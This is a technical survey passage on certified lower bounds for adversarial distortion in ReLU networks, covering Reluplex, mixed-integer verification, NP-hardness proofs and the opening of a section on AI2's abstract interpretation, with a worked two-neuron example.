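# Certified lower bounds on adversarial distortion for ReLU networks: AI2 and the methods that followed

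## What a certified lower bound on distortion is

For a given trained neural network and input, a certified lower bound on adversarial distortion is a number with a proof that no change to the input up to that size can alter the class the network assigns. The need for such proofs goes back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

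Ordinary software often has a specification that it can be checked against. An image classifier has none because, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. Robustness to small changes is a more modest requirement that doesn't need such a definition. Programs that try to prove it are called verifiers. Exact solvers for small networks appeared in 2017. A year later, the system AI2 applied abstract interpretation, a theory for running a program on a whole set of inputs at once, and faster methods followed.

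### The network, the norm and the margin

A feedforward ReLU network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and replaces every negative entry by zero. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, write the output of layer $k$ as

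$$\phi_k(x) = \sigma\left(W^{(k)}\phi_{k-1}(x) + b^{(k)}\right), \qquad \sigma(y) = \max(y, 0), \qquad \phi_0(x) = x.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The last layer has no ReLU, and its outputs $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$ are the class scores. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

Measuring the size of a change $\delta$ requires choosing a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate, the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length. For an image, an $\ell_\infty$ limit lets every pixel change by up to that limit at the same time, while an $\ell_1$ limit restricts the total change across all pixels. The inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of the starting point $x_0$ form a ball of radius $\epsilon$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this ball is a box, or a square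 in two dimensions.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. With several rivals the smallest of these differences decides, so Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, call a network robust at $x_0$ when

$$\min_{\|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon}\ \min_{j \ne c}\ \left(f_c(x) - f_j(x)\right) > 0,$$

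where $c$ is the correct class. Experimenters usually skip the images that the network gets wrong to begin with, so the correct class and the predicted class coincide.

The minimum adversarial distortion, $r_0$, is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines it slightly more precisely, as the infimum of the radii at which a misclassified input exists. The infimum accounts for ties. When the margin is exactly zero, two classes share the top score, and the prediction may change only just beyond that point. The inequality above treats a tie as a failure, but the infimum is the same whether or not ties count as failures, provided the margin then becomes negative.

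A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show all of this with numbers. In this two-neuron example the starting point is $(0,0)$ and the hidden neurons receive

$$a = x_1 + x_2, \qquad b = x_1 - x_2.$$

The correct class has the constant score 1. Its only rival has the score $\max(0,a) + \max(0,b)$. The margin is therefore

$$m(x) = 1 - \max(0, a) - \max(0, b),$$

which equals 1 at the start. At the point $(1/2, 0)$ both $a$ and $b$ equal $1/2$ and the margin is zero. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm that point lies at distance $1/2$, so $r_0$ is at most $1/2$. Whether some nearer point also brings the margin to zero is a question that no amount of trying out points can close.

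### Attacks from above, proofs from below

An attack searches for a nearby input that the network misclassifies, usually by following the gradient of the scores. If it finds one, the distance to that input is an upper bound on $r_0$, because $r_0$ is the size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification. A failed attack doesn't prove that no such input exists. A lower bound requires a proof because it covers every point in a ball, and there are infinitely many. Zero is always a valid lower bound but a useless one, so the aim is to prove a bound close to $r_0$ in a reasonable computing time.

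Weng and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds on the minimum distortion for 100 MNIST images of handwritten digits, using one randomly chosen wrong class as the target for each image. For a two-layer network with only 20 hidden neurons, an exact solver could also compute the true minimum. The average $\ell_\infty$ distances were as follows.

| Quantity | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Certified lower bound | 0.031 |
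| Exact minimum distortion | 0.078 |
| Best attack | 0.081 |

The attack distance was very close to the true minimum distortion, which was about 2.5 times the certified bound. With 1,024 hidden neurons, the exact solver was no longer feasible. The same method certified 0.031 on average and the attack reached 0.129, so the true average lies between them. Gaps of this size are common. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested ten MNIST images on networks trained without a certification method, and found that the attack distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one.

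Some numbers look like lower bounds but are not certificates. One is the CLEVER score, which several of the same researchers had proposed shortly before in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). The method samples gradients around the input, uses them to estimate how steeply the margin can fall, and converts that steepness into a distance. On the 20-neuron network, the score averaged 0.043, which is below the exact 0.078 and closer to it than the certificate. But a sample can miss the steepest place, so for any particular image the score may exceed $r_0$ without warning.

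A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every query. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes a proof as 1, a counterexample as −1 and an inconclusive run as 0, so a complete verifier never returns 0. Soundness is essential. A sound but incomplete verifier may fail to prove many true statements, but any proof it gives is as reliable as one from an exact solver.

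Albarghouthi's textbook divides the field into constraint-based methods, which are complete, and abstraction-based methods, which are approximate. Researchers accept approximation because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Incomplete verifiers instead compute a lower bound on the minimum margin, which takes less computation. If this bound is positive, so is the true minimum, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) counts that as a deterministic certificate. It distinguishes such certificates from the guarantees of randomized smoothing, which hold only with high probability.

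### On, off and unstable neurons

Exact answers are possible because the ReLU consists of two straight pieces. A neuron is off when its input is negative, in which case it outputs zero, and on when its input is positive, in which case it outputs that input unchanged. Suppose that a neuron's input always lies between $l$ and $u$ over some ball of network inputs. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is on throughout the ball, and if $u \le 0$, it is off. If $l < 0 < u$, it may be either, and it is called unstable.

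Stability depends on the region as well as on the network. Around $(0,0)$ both neurons of the two-neuron example are unstable at every positive radius, because $a$ and $b$ are zero at the centre and take both signs nearby. Around the point $(1/4, 0)$, with $\ell_\infty$ radius $1/10$, both $a$ and $b$ stay between 0.05 and 0.45, so both neurons are on and the margin is $1 - 2x_1$. In a deep network the exact range of a neuron is hard to compute, so verifiers use intervals that may be wider than the exact range. A verifier may then treat a stable neuron as unstable, which is safe but reduces precision. It will not treat an unstable neuron as stable.

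Once the state of every neuron is known, the network is linear. One can replace each ReLU layer by a diagonal matrix $\Lambda^{(k)}$ with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, so that

$$\phi_k(x) = \Lambda^{(k)}\left(W^{(k)}\phi_{k-1}(x) + b^{(k)}\right),$$

and a chain of such steps multiplies out to a single matrix and a single bias. (Strictly, the result is affine, a linear map plus a constant.) The inputs that produce a given pattern of states satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one per neuron. In the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ norms, finding the smallest margin within one pattern is thus a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

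The trouble is that $k$ unstable neurons can have up to $2^k$ patterns, which is about a trillion for 40 neurons. The actual number can be much smaller because neurons constrain each other. Troxell and colleagues build test networks around such constraints. In one design, two neurons receive the same signal $s$ with different biases, $s + b_i$ and $s + c_i$, where $b_i > c_i$. Whenever the neuron with the smaller bias is on, the other is too, so only three of the four combinations can occur. A verifier that treats each neuron separately does not account for this constraint.

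All four patterns occur in the two-neuron example, and four cases are few enough to solve by hand. We consider the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $(0,0)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

| First neuron ($a$) | Second neuron ($b$) | Margin | Smallest margin in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $1 - 2x_1$ | $1 - 2\epsilon$ |
| on | off | $1 - x_1 - x_2$ | $1 - 2\epsilon$ |
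| off | on | $1 - x_1 + x_2$ | $1 - 2\epsilon$ |
| off | off | $1$ | $1$ |

The smallest margin over the ball is $1 - 2\epsilon$, which is positive exactly when $\epsilon < 1/2$. The margin is zero at the point $(1/2, 0)$ and negative just beyond it, so $r_0 = 1/2$. In the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms, $r_0$ is also $1/2$. A change is never smaller in these norms than in $\ell_\infty$, so $r_0$ is at least $1/2$, and the change $(1/2, 0)$ has size $1/2$ in all three.

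Within the ball, $a$ can reach $2\epsilon$ at the corner $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$, and $b$ can reach $2\epsilon$ at the corner $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$. They cannot both do so at the same point, because $a + b = 2x_1$ never exceeds $2\epsilon$. A verifier that keeps only the two separate ranges has to allow for a rival score that no input in the ball produces, so it will certify a lower bound of less than $1/2$.

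### From a yes-or-no answer to a radius

A verifier usually takes a radius and checks whether it can prove robustness at that radius. Bisection turns these results into a lower bound on $r_0$. The search keeps a radius with a proof, initially zero, and a larger radius without one, and tests their midpoint. If the proof succeeds, the midpoint replaces the smaller radius. Otherwise, it replaces the larger one. The search repeats this until the gap is small enough, and the smaller radius is then the certified radius.

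The search varies little from paper to paper. Weng and colleagues allow at most 15 steps. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) first tests a radius of 0.01, increases it until a proof fails, and then starts halving the interval. On the two-neuron example, a complete verifier that starts with the interval from 0 to 1 finds a counterexample at $1/2$ and then proves $1/4$, $3/8$, $7/16$ and so on. After 15 tests, its certified radius is about 0.49997.

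Bisection makes sense because true robustness is monotone. A smaller ball lies inside a larger one, so a network that is robust at one radius is robust at every smaller radius. An incomplete verifier's results may not be monotone. It may prove robustness at radius 0.3 but fail at 0.2, for instance because it chooses new approximations for each radius and chooses poor ones at 0.2. The proof at 0.3 is still valid and also covers radius 0.2. But a search that tests 0.2 first will move down and never try 0.3, so it will report a bound that is correct but smaller than the verifier could have proved.

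The upper end of the interval is an upper bound on $r_0$ only if it comes from a counterexample, because an incomplete verifier's failure at some radius gives no information about $r_0$. In the procedure of Elsaleh and colleagues, a proof raises the lower bound to the tested radius, and a counterexample lowers the upper bound to its distance from $x_0$, which may be well below the tested radius. If the verifier runs out of time, neither bound changes, and the search tries another radius in the same interval.

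Many experimenters avoid the search by fixing one radius in advance and running the verifier once per image. They then report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at that radius. This takes less computation than finding a radius for each image, but it doesn't show whether an image failed verification narrowly or by a wide margin.

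Verifiers are most likely to time out near $r_0$, where their answers matter most for locating it. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports queries over radii from 0.001 to 0.4, in steps of 0.02 and then of 0.002, with an hour allowed for each. The timeouts clustered where the answers changed from robust to non-robust. This is expected, because the smallest margin is close to zero near $r_0$ and only an almost exact calculation can determine its sign. In the two-neuron example, that margin is 0.002 at radius 0.499. Elsaleh and colleagues tried to bracket the radius to within 0.001 for 1,000 MNIST images, on a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Their baseline verifier succeeded for 160 images within the time limit, and for 185 when it could reuse combinations of neuron states that earlier queries had ruled out.

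## Exact search and its hardness, 2013 to 2018

The earliest certified lower bound is as old as the first report of adversarial examples. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much a network can amplify a change to its input. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so only the weight matrices can amplify a change. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can do so. For a network with $K$ hidden layers, this gives

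$$|m(x) - m(x_0)| \le \|w\| \cdot \|W^{(K)}\| \cdots \|W^{(1)}\| \cdot \|x - x_0\|,$$

where $w$ is the row of weights that turns the last hidden layer into the margin $m$. If $L$ is the product of the norms, the margin cannot reach zero until the change has size $m(x_0)/L$, and that number is the certified lower bound.

In the two-neuron example, the first matrix has rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and $w$ is $(-1, -1)$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the operator norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which is 2 for both the first matrix and $w$. The product is 4 and the margin at the start is 1, so the certified bound is $1/4$, half of the true $r_0$. The calculation allows $a$ and $b$ each to rise by $2\epsilon$ at the same time, although no input in the ball produces both rises. In the $\ell_2$ norm, both operator norms are $\sqrt{2}$, their product is 2, and the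 bound is exactly $1/2$.

On trained networks, the $\ell_\infty$ bound is nearly useless. Weng and colleagues computed an average bound of 0.00263 for their two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons, while attacks needed a distortion of 0.129. With a third layer, the bound fell to 0.00007 while attacks needed 0.148, so the ratio between the two grew from about 50 to about 2,000. The bound is loose because each layer's norm describes the worst input for that layer, and the previous layer may never produce anything like it. The gap was much smaller in the $\ell_2$ norm, where the bound for the two-layer network was 0.40 and attacks needed 1.88.

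Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko improved on this in 2017 by replacing the product with a local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the margin can change inside a ball around $x_0$. In the two-neuron example, the margin has the gradient $(-2, 0)$ when both neurons are on, and $(-1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$ when only one is. An $\ell_\infty$ change of size $\epsilon$ therefore lowers the margin by at most $2\epsilon$, which gives the exact answer, $1/2$. But their method covered only one hidden layer and required a continuously differentiable network, which rules out the ReLU because it has a kink at zero. Finding the steepest gradient exactly in a ReLU network means comparing the activation patterns, and there may be exponentially many.

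### Reluplex

Exact solvers search directly for a counterexample until they find one or rule out every case. The best known of the 2017 solvers is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs. AI2 used it as a point of comparison a year later.

Simplex stores a value and a permitted range for every variable, along with a set of linear equations relating the variables. The values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their ranges. At each step the algorithm moves one such value back into range and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. This may require a pivot, which means solving an equation for a different variable. If a variable is out of range and no other variable can be adjusted within its own range to correct it, the constraints have no solution.

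Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and allows their values to violate the ReLU constraint temporarily during the search.

1. Set every variable to zero.
2. While some variable is out of range, correct it with the ordinary simplex steps.
3. If every variable is in range but some neuron's output differs from the ReLU of its input, change one of the two to match the other, pivoting first if necessary. Then return to step 2.
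4. If the same neuron keeps needing repair, split the query into a case where the neuron is off and a case where it is on, and search each separately.
5. Stop with a counterexample when all ranges and all ReLUs hold. Stop with a proof when every case has ended in a contradiction.

Suppose we ask whether the two-neuron example has a counterexample at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.6. A counterexample must have inputs between −0.6 and 0.6 and give the rival a score $s = a^+ + b^+$ of at least 1, where $a^+$ and $b^+$ are the outputs of the two neurons.

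| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $a$ | $a^+$ | $b$ | $b^+$ | $s$ | Next problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $s$ is below 1 |
| Raise $s$, using $a^+$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $a^+$ does not match $a$ |
| Raise $a$, using $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $x_1$ is above 0.6 |
| Lower $x_1$, using $x_2$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | $b^+$ does not match $b$ |
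| Raise $b^+$, using $s$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | none |

The search found the counterexample $(0.6, 0.4)$, which has a margin of −0.2, without splitting. At radius 0.4, no counterexample exists. Reluplex then has to split, and it reaches a contradiction in each case because the rival's score never exceeds 0.8.

Splitting takes the most computation, so Katz and colleagues split a neuron only after it had needed five repairs. They also used the equations to narrow the ranges of variables during the search, which can make a neuron stable so that it needs no split. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough for all the others to become stable. When a contradiction depends only on an early split, Reluplex undoes all the later splits at once.

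Reluplex's test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks, each with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. The general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none, and the optimisation package Gurobi solved three.

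Harder properties took far longer. One required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 2.7 hours each on average, with 1.5 million splits in total, and timed out on the other four. Another property took 50 hours on a single network. Robustness queries also took longer as the radius grew. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and four hours at radius 0.1. Image classifiers have many more inputs than these networks, and Weng and colleagues found Reluplex feasible on MNIST only for networks with fewer than 100 neurons.

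### One binary variable per unstable neuron

In 2017, several groups instead translated the whole query into a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be integers. This let them use solvers that other industries had refined for decades. The most effective version was MIPVerify, the verifier from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017).

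Consider an unstable neuron with input $t$ between $l$ and $u$, where $l < 0 < u$, and output $y$. The encoding adds a binary variable $d$, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and four inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge t, \qquad y \le u\,d, \qquad y \le t - l\,(1 - d).$$

When $d = 0$, the third inequality becomes $y \le 0$, so combined with the first it gives $y = 0$. The second then gives $t \le 0$, and the fourth reduces to the known bound $t \ge l$. When $d = 1$, the fourth becomes $y \le t$, so combined with the second it gives $y = t$. The first then gives $t \ge 0$, and the third reduces to the known bound $t \le u$. Stable neurons need no binary variable.

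The solver begins by letting each $d$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The minimum of this program is never higher than the true smallest margin, so if it is positive, the network is robust and the search can stop. Otherwise the solver fixes one binary variable at 0 and then at 1, solving again each time. In the two-neuron example at radius 0.4, both neurons have inputs between −0.8 and 0.8.

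| First neuron ($a$) | Second neuron ($b$) | Smallest margin in the linear program |
|---|---|---|
| undecided | undecided | −0.2 |
| off | undecided | 0.2 |
| on | undecided | −0.2 |
| on | off | 0.2 |
| on | on | 0.2 |

The three rows that need no further splitting cover every possibility, and each has a margin of 0.2, so the network is robust at this radius. The solver didn't have to split the second neuron when the first was off. Later verifiers designed specifically for neural networks built on the same kind of search.

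Mixed-integer programs can also minimise the distance to a misclassified input directly, without bisection. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, one extra variable is an upper bound on the change in every coordinate, and the solver minimises that variable. The $\ell_1$ norm also keeps the problem linear, while $\ell_2$ makes the objective quadratic.

MIPVerify ran on Gurobi, the package that had timed out on five of Katz and colleagues' eight queries. Much of MIPVerify's speed came from tighter values of $l$ and $u$. It first computes them with interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest and largest contributions to a neuron's input. It then solves linear programs to narrow the range only if the neuron still looks unstable. Some earlier encodings had used one large constant $M$ in place of both $-l$ and $u$. When Tjeng and colleagues did the same on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, the average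 time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

On networks small enough for both to handle, MIPVerify found minimum distortions 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. It also produced the first exact robustness figure for an MNIST classifier at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.1. On the network with 4,804 ReLUs, 4.38% of test images were misclassified or had an adversarial example within that distance, and the verifier proved the rest robust. A standard attack had found adversarial examples for 4.11%, and the best earlier proof had given an upper bound of 5.82%.

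The largest network had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 images. The solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. That result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because the network misclassified 73% of the unmodified test images and its training had made it easier to verify. The MNIST results at radius 0.1 show how much training affects verification.

| Network | Training method | ReLUs | Unstable on average | Mean time per image |
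|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | Certified, by linear programming | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | Certified, by linear programming | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | On adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| One hidden layer | Certified, by semidefinite programming | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took almost forty times as long as the other. The 500-neuron network was the slowest. The number of unstable neurons predicts the time much better than the total number of neurons does, although the weights and the number of rival classes left to rule out also matter.

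### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. A feedforward network, however, has no loops and only finitely many activation patterns, so an exact search always ends, though it can take a long time.

Proving a problem NP-complete is the standard way to show that it probably has no fast algorithm. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. In verification, the question is whether a region of inputs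 contains a point that produces a given kind of output, and the proposed solution is such a point, called a counterexample.

Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, into this question. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not $x$" as $1 - x$, and it computes a clause with the entries $q_1, q_2, q_3$ as

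$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

Each clause's value is 1 if at least one of its entries is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The last neuron adds up these values. With $n$ clauses, some input makes the sum equal to $n$ exactly when the formula has a solution.

The inputs of a real network can also take values between 0 and 1, and here the original proof went wrong. Katz and colleagues tried to keep each input close to 0 or 1 by requiring

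$$\max(0,\ \varepsilon - x) + \max(0,\ x - 1 + \varepsilon)$$

to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$, for a small $\varepsilon$. But $x = 1/2$ makes the expression zero and passes the test. If every input is $1/2$, the entries of each clause add up to $3/2$, every clause outputs 1, and even a formula without a solution appears to have one. Requiring the expression to equal $\varepsilon$ closes this gap, because among the inputs from 0 to 1 only 0 and 1 themselves reach that value.

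Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired problems in both halves of the proof, so the original paper's conclusion stands. To show membership in NP, they propose a state, on or off, for every ReLU. They don't propose a counterexample directly because its coordinates might take too many digits to write down. Fixing the states leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time and, if it has a solution, has one of manageable length. They also proved that the problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

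### Approximating the distortion

Many NP-complete problems are easy to approximate. A verifier that always certified at least half of $r_0$ would be very useful, even if it never found $r_0$ exactly. Weng and colleagues measured the quality of a certified bound $r$ by the ratio $r_0 / r$, which is 1 for an exact bound, and proved the following theorem for the $\ell_1$ norm.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum $\ell_1$ distortion of every ReLU network with $n$ neurons to within a factor of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$.

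Here $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The theorem rules out any constant ratio, including 2, and even a ratio that grows with the size of the network, if it grows more slowly than the logarithm.

The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. Earlier work showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest number of sets within a factor of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ for $n$ elements. Weng and colleagues turn each set cover problem into a network whose minimum distortion gives the answer.

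The network has one input $u_j$ for each of the $d$ sets, and the starting point is all zeros. Choosing a set means raising its input to 1, so the $\ell_1$ distance from the starting point equals the number of chosen sets. If inputs could only be 0 or 1, one hidden neuron per element could detect whether any set containing that element had been chosen, and the output could turn positive when all elements were covered.

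With real inputs, an attacker might raise many inputs a little instead of a few inputs fully. To prevent this, the network first computes

$$t_j = \max\left(0,\ u_j - 1 + \tfrac{1}{d}\right) - \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{d} - u_j\right),$$

which is positive only when $u_j$ exceeds $1 - 1/d$. For each element it takes the largest $t_j$ among the sets that contain it, and the output is the smallest of these values over all elements. The output is negative at the starting point. It becomes positive only when every element belongs to some set whose input is above $1 - 1/d$. If the smallest cover has $k$ sets, then

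$$r_0 = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{d}\right) k.$$

For example, covering the elements 1, 2 and 3 with the sets $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{3\}$ requires at least two sets, so $k = 2$, and the minimum distortion $r_0$ is $4/3$. Any algorithm that approximates $r_0$ within some ratio also approximates the size of the smallest cover within that ratio, so a fast verifier that approximated $r_0$ closely enough would contradict the hardness result for set cover.

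Computing the maximum or minimum of several numbers also requires ReLUs, so the network may have many more neurons than the puzzle has elements. If $n$ counts every ReLU, the constant in front of the logarithm may be lower than 1, but the unavoidable ratio still grows without limit as networks get larger.

### Worst cases and trained networks

All of these theorems concern the worst case. They imply that every fast verifier must fail or give a poor bound on some networks, but the networks in the proofs are built to encode logic problems and are not trained classifiers. A fast verifier could give excellent bounds on every network in practical use without contradicting the theorems. The theorems also don't explain why a particular trained network is slow to verify. Later work has examined how far the hardness extends beyond the original constructions.

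Verification can be easier when the network has few inputs. A network with $\ell$ layers, at most $n$ neurons in each hidden layer and $d$ inputs has at most on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ linear regions, and an algorithm can check them one by one. For fixed $\ell$ and $d$ this takes time polynomial in $n$, but the exponent soon becomes impractically large as $d$ grows. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, two inputs give at most 5,051 regions, but ten inputs can give about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$, and an MNIST image has 784 inputs. One might hope for an algorithm whose running time grows quickly with $d$ but only as a fixed power of $n$.

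Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that no such algorithm exists under standard assumptions, even for one hidden layer. They take the problem of finding $k$ points in a graph that are all connected to each other, and turn it into a network whose number of inputs grows in proportion to $k$. A verifier that is fast on networks with few inputs would then find such points faster than complexity theorists think possible. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT requires exponential time, any algorithm needs at least $n^{cd}$ time for some constant $c > 0$ when the depth is fixed. Going through all the regions is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case.

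Depth alone is also enough to make the problem hard. Froese and colleagues showed that deciding whether a network's output can ever be positive is NP-hard even with a single input, if the number of layers may grow. They also showed that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and that even approximating it is NP-hard with two or more. This limits Hein and Andriushchenko's approach too, since any fast method for ReLU networks must use an upper bound on the steepness that may be far too high.

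*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) showed that adding a little random noise to the weights of a hard network does not always make it easy to verify. The simplex algorithm, by contrast, is slow on some carefully constructed problems but fast on average once noise is added to them. The argument again encodes 3-SAT, with four ReLUs for each of $m$ clauses, but here the network's largest output is exactly one third of the maximum number of clauses that can be true together.

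It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which all clauses can be true from those in which at most 90% can. The largest output is $20m/60$ for the satisfiable formulas and at most $18m/60$ for the others, so both are at least $m/60$ from the verification threshold of $19m/60$. Noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, on every weight and bias shifts the output by less than $0.01m$ on average, which is smaller than that distance. The answer stays the same with probability at least $1 - e^{-m/8}$. An exact verifier that was fast on average for every network with such noise would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for all of NP. Soltanalian states that this does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

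The evidence for trained networks has to come from experiments, and it is mixed. On the certified MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues' solver settled more than 95% of the images at radius 0.1 without splitting any neurons. On the network with 500 ReLUs, it solved an average of 4,641 linear programs per image and ran out of time on 16% of the images. Many of that network's weights were close to zero. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second to zero, and rescaled the rest, the share of timeouts fell to 3%. The test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

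## AI2, 2018

AI2 encloses all the inputs in one geometric shape, computes a second shape that encloses everything the first layer can output, and continues this way to the last layer. This takes a single pass and avoids the case splitting that makes exact solvers slow. However, the shapes usually also contain values that no input produces, so AI2 can fail to prove a true property.

AI2 stands for "Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence". Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) based the method on abstract interpretation, a theory that computer scientists had developed four decades earlier to check ordinary programs.

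### Abstract interpretation

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented the theory as a single account of several program analysis techniques that had seemed unrelated. If a program takes a number between 0 and 10 and adds 1, nobody can run it on every real number in that range, but an analyser can add 1 to both ends of the interval and conclude that the result lies between 1 and 11 for every input.

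Most programs contain loops, and an analyser may have to go round a loop many times before its intervals stop growing. Much of the theory deals with making this process end. A feedforward network has no loops, so the analysis passes through each layer only once.

Cousot (2008) explains in *Abstract Interpretation* that a tool for checking ordinary programs must sometimes run forever, miss errors, or raise false alarms, which are warnings about errors that cannot occur. A tool that always finishes and is sound, meaning that it misses no errors, must therefore raise some false alarms. Exact solvers for ReLU networks can finish without raising any, so AI2 allows false alarms only to save time.

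The definitions are short. Let $f$ be a function, such as one layer of a network. Its concrete transformer $T_f$ maps a set of inputs to the exact set of outputs:

$$T_f(X) = \{f(x) \mid x \in X\}.$$

For an infinite set, a computer usually cannot calculate this directly. It works instead with an abstract domain, a family of shapes that it can store. Two functions connect shapes with sets. The abstraction function $\alpha$ takes a set and returns a shape that contains it, and the concretization function $\gamma$ takes a shape and returns the set of all points in it. An abstract transformer $T_f^{\#}$ maps shapes to shapes, and it is sound if, for every shape $a$,

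$$T_f(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(T_f^{\#}(a)).$$

The new shape must contain every output that $f$ produces from a point in the old one. It may also contain other points, which Gehr and colleagues call spurious.

If the condition holds for each layer, it also holds for the whole network $N$. The first layer's shape contains all the values that the layer can output, and the second layer's shape contains the result of applying that layer to each of them, and so on. To prove that every input in $X$ leads to an output in some set $C$, it is therefore enough to show that

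$$\gamma(T_N^{\#}(\alpha(X))) \subseteq C.$$

For robustness, $C$ is the set of score vectors in which the correct class has the highest score. If part of the final shape lies outside $C$, that part may contain a real misclassification or only spurious points, so a failed proof doesn't show whether the network is robust. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same definitions, on networks of up to 13.6 million neurons.

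### Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra

How many spurious points there are depends on the domain. Gehr and colleagues compare three domains on the four points $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(2,2)$, and on the function

$$y_1 = 2x_1 - x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2.$$

The property to prove is $y_1 \ge -2$. It is true, since the four values of $y_1$ are −1, 1, −1 and 2.

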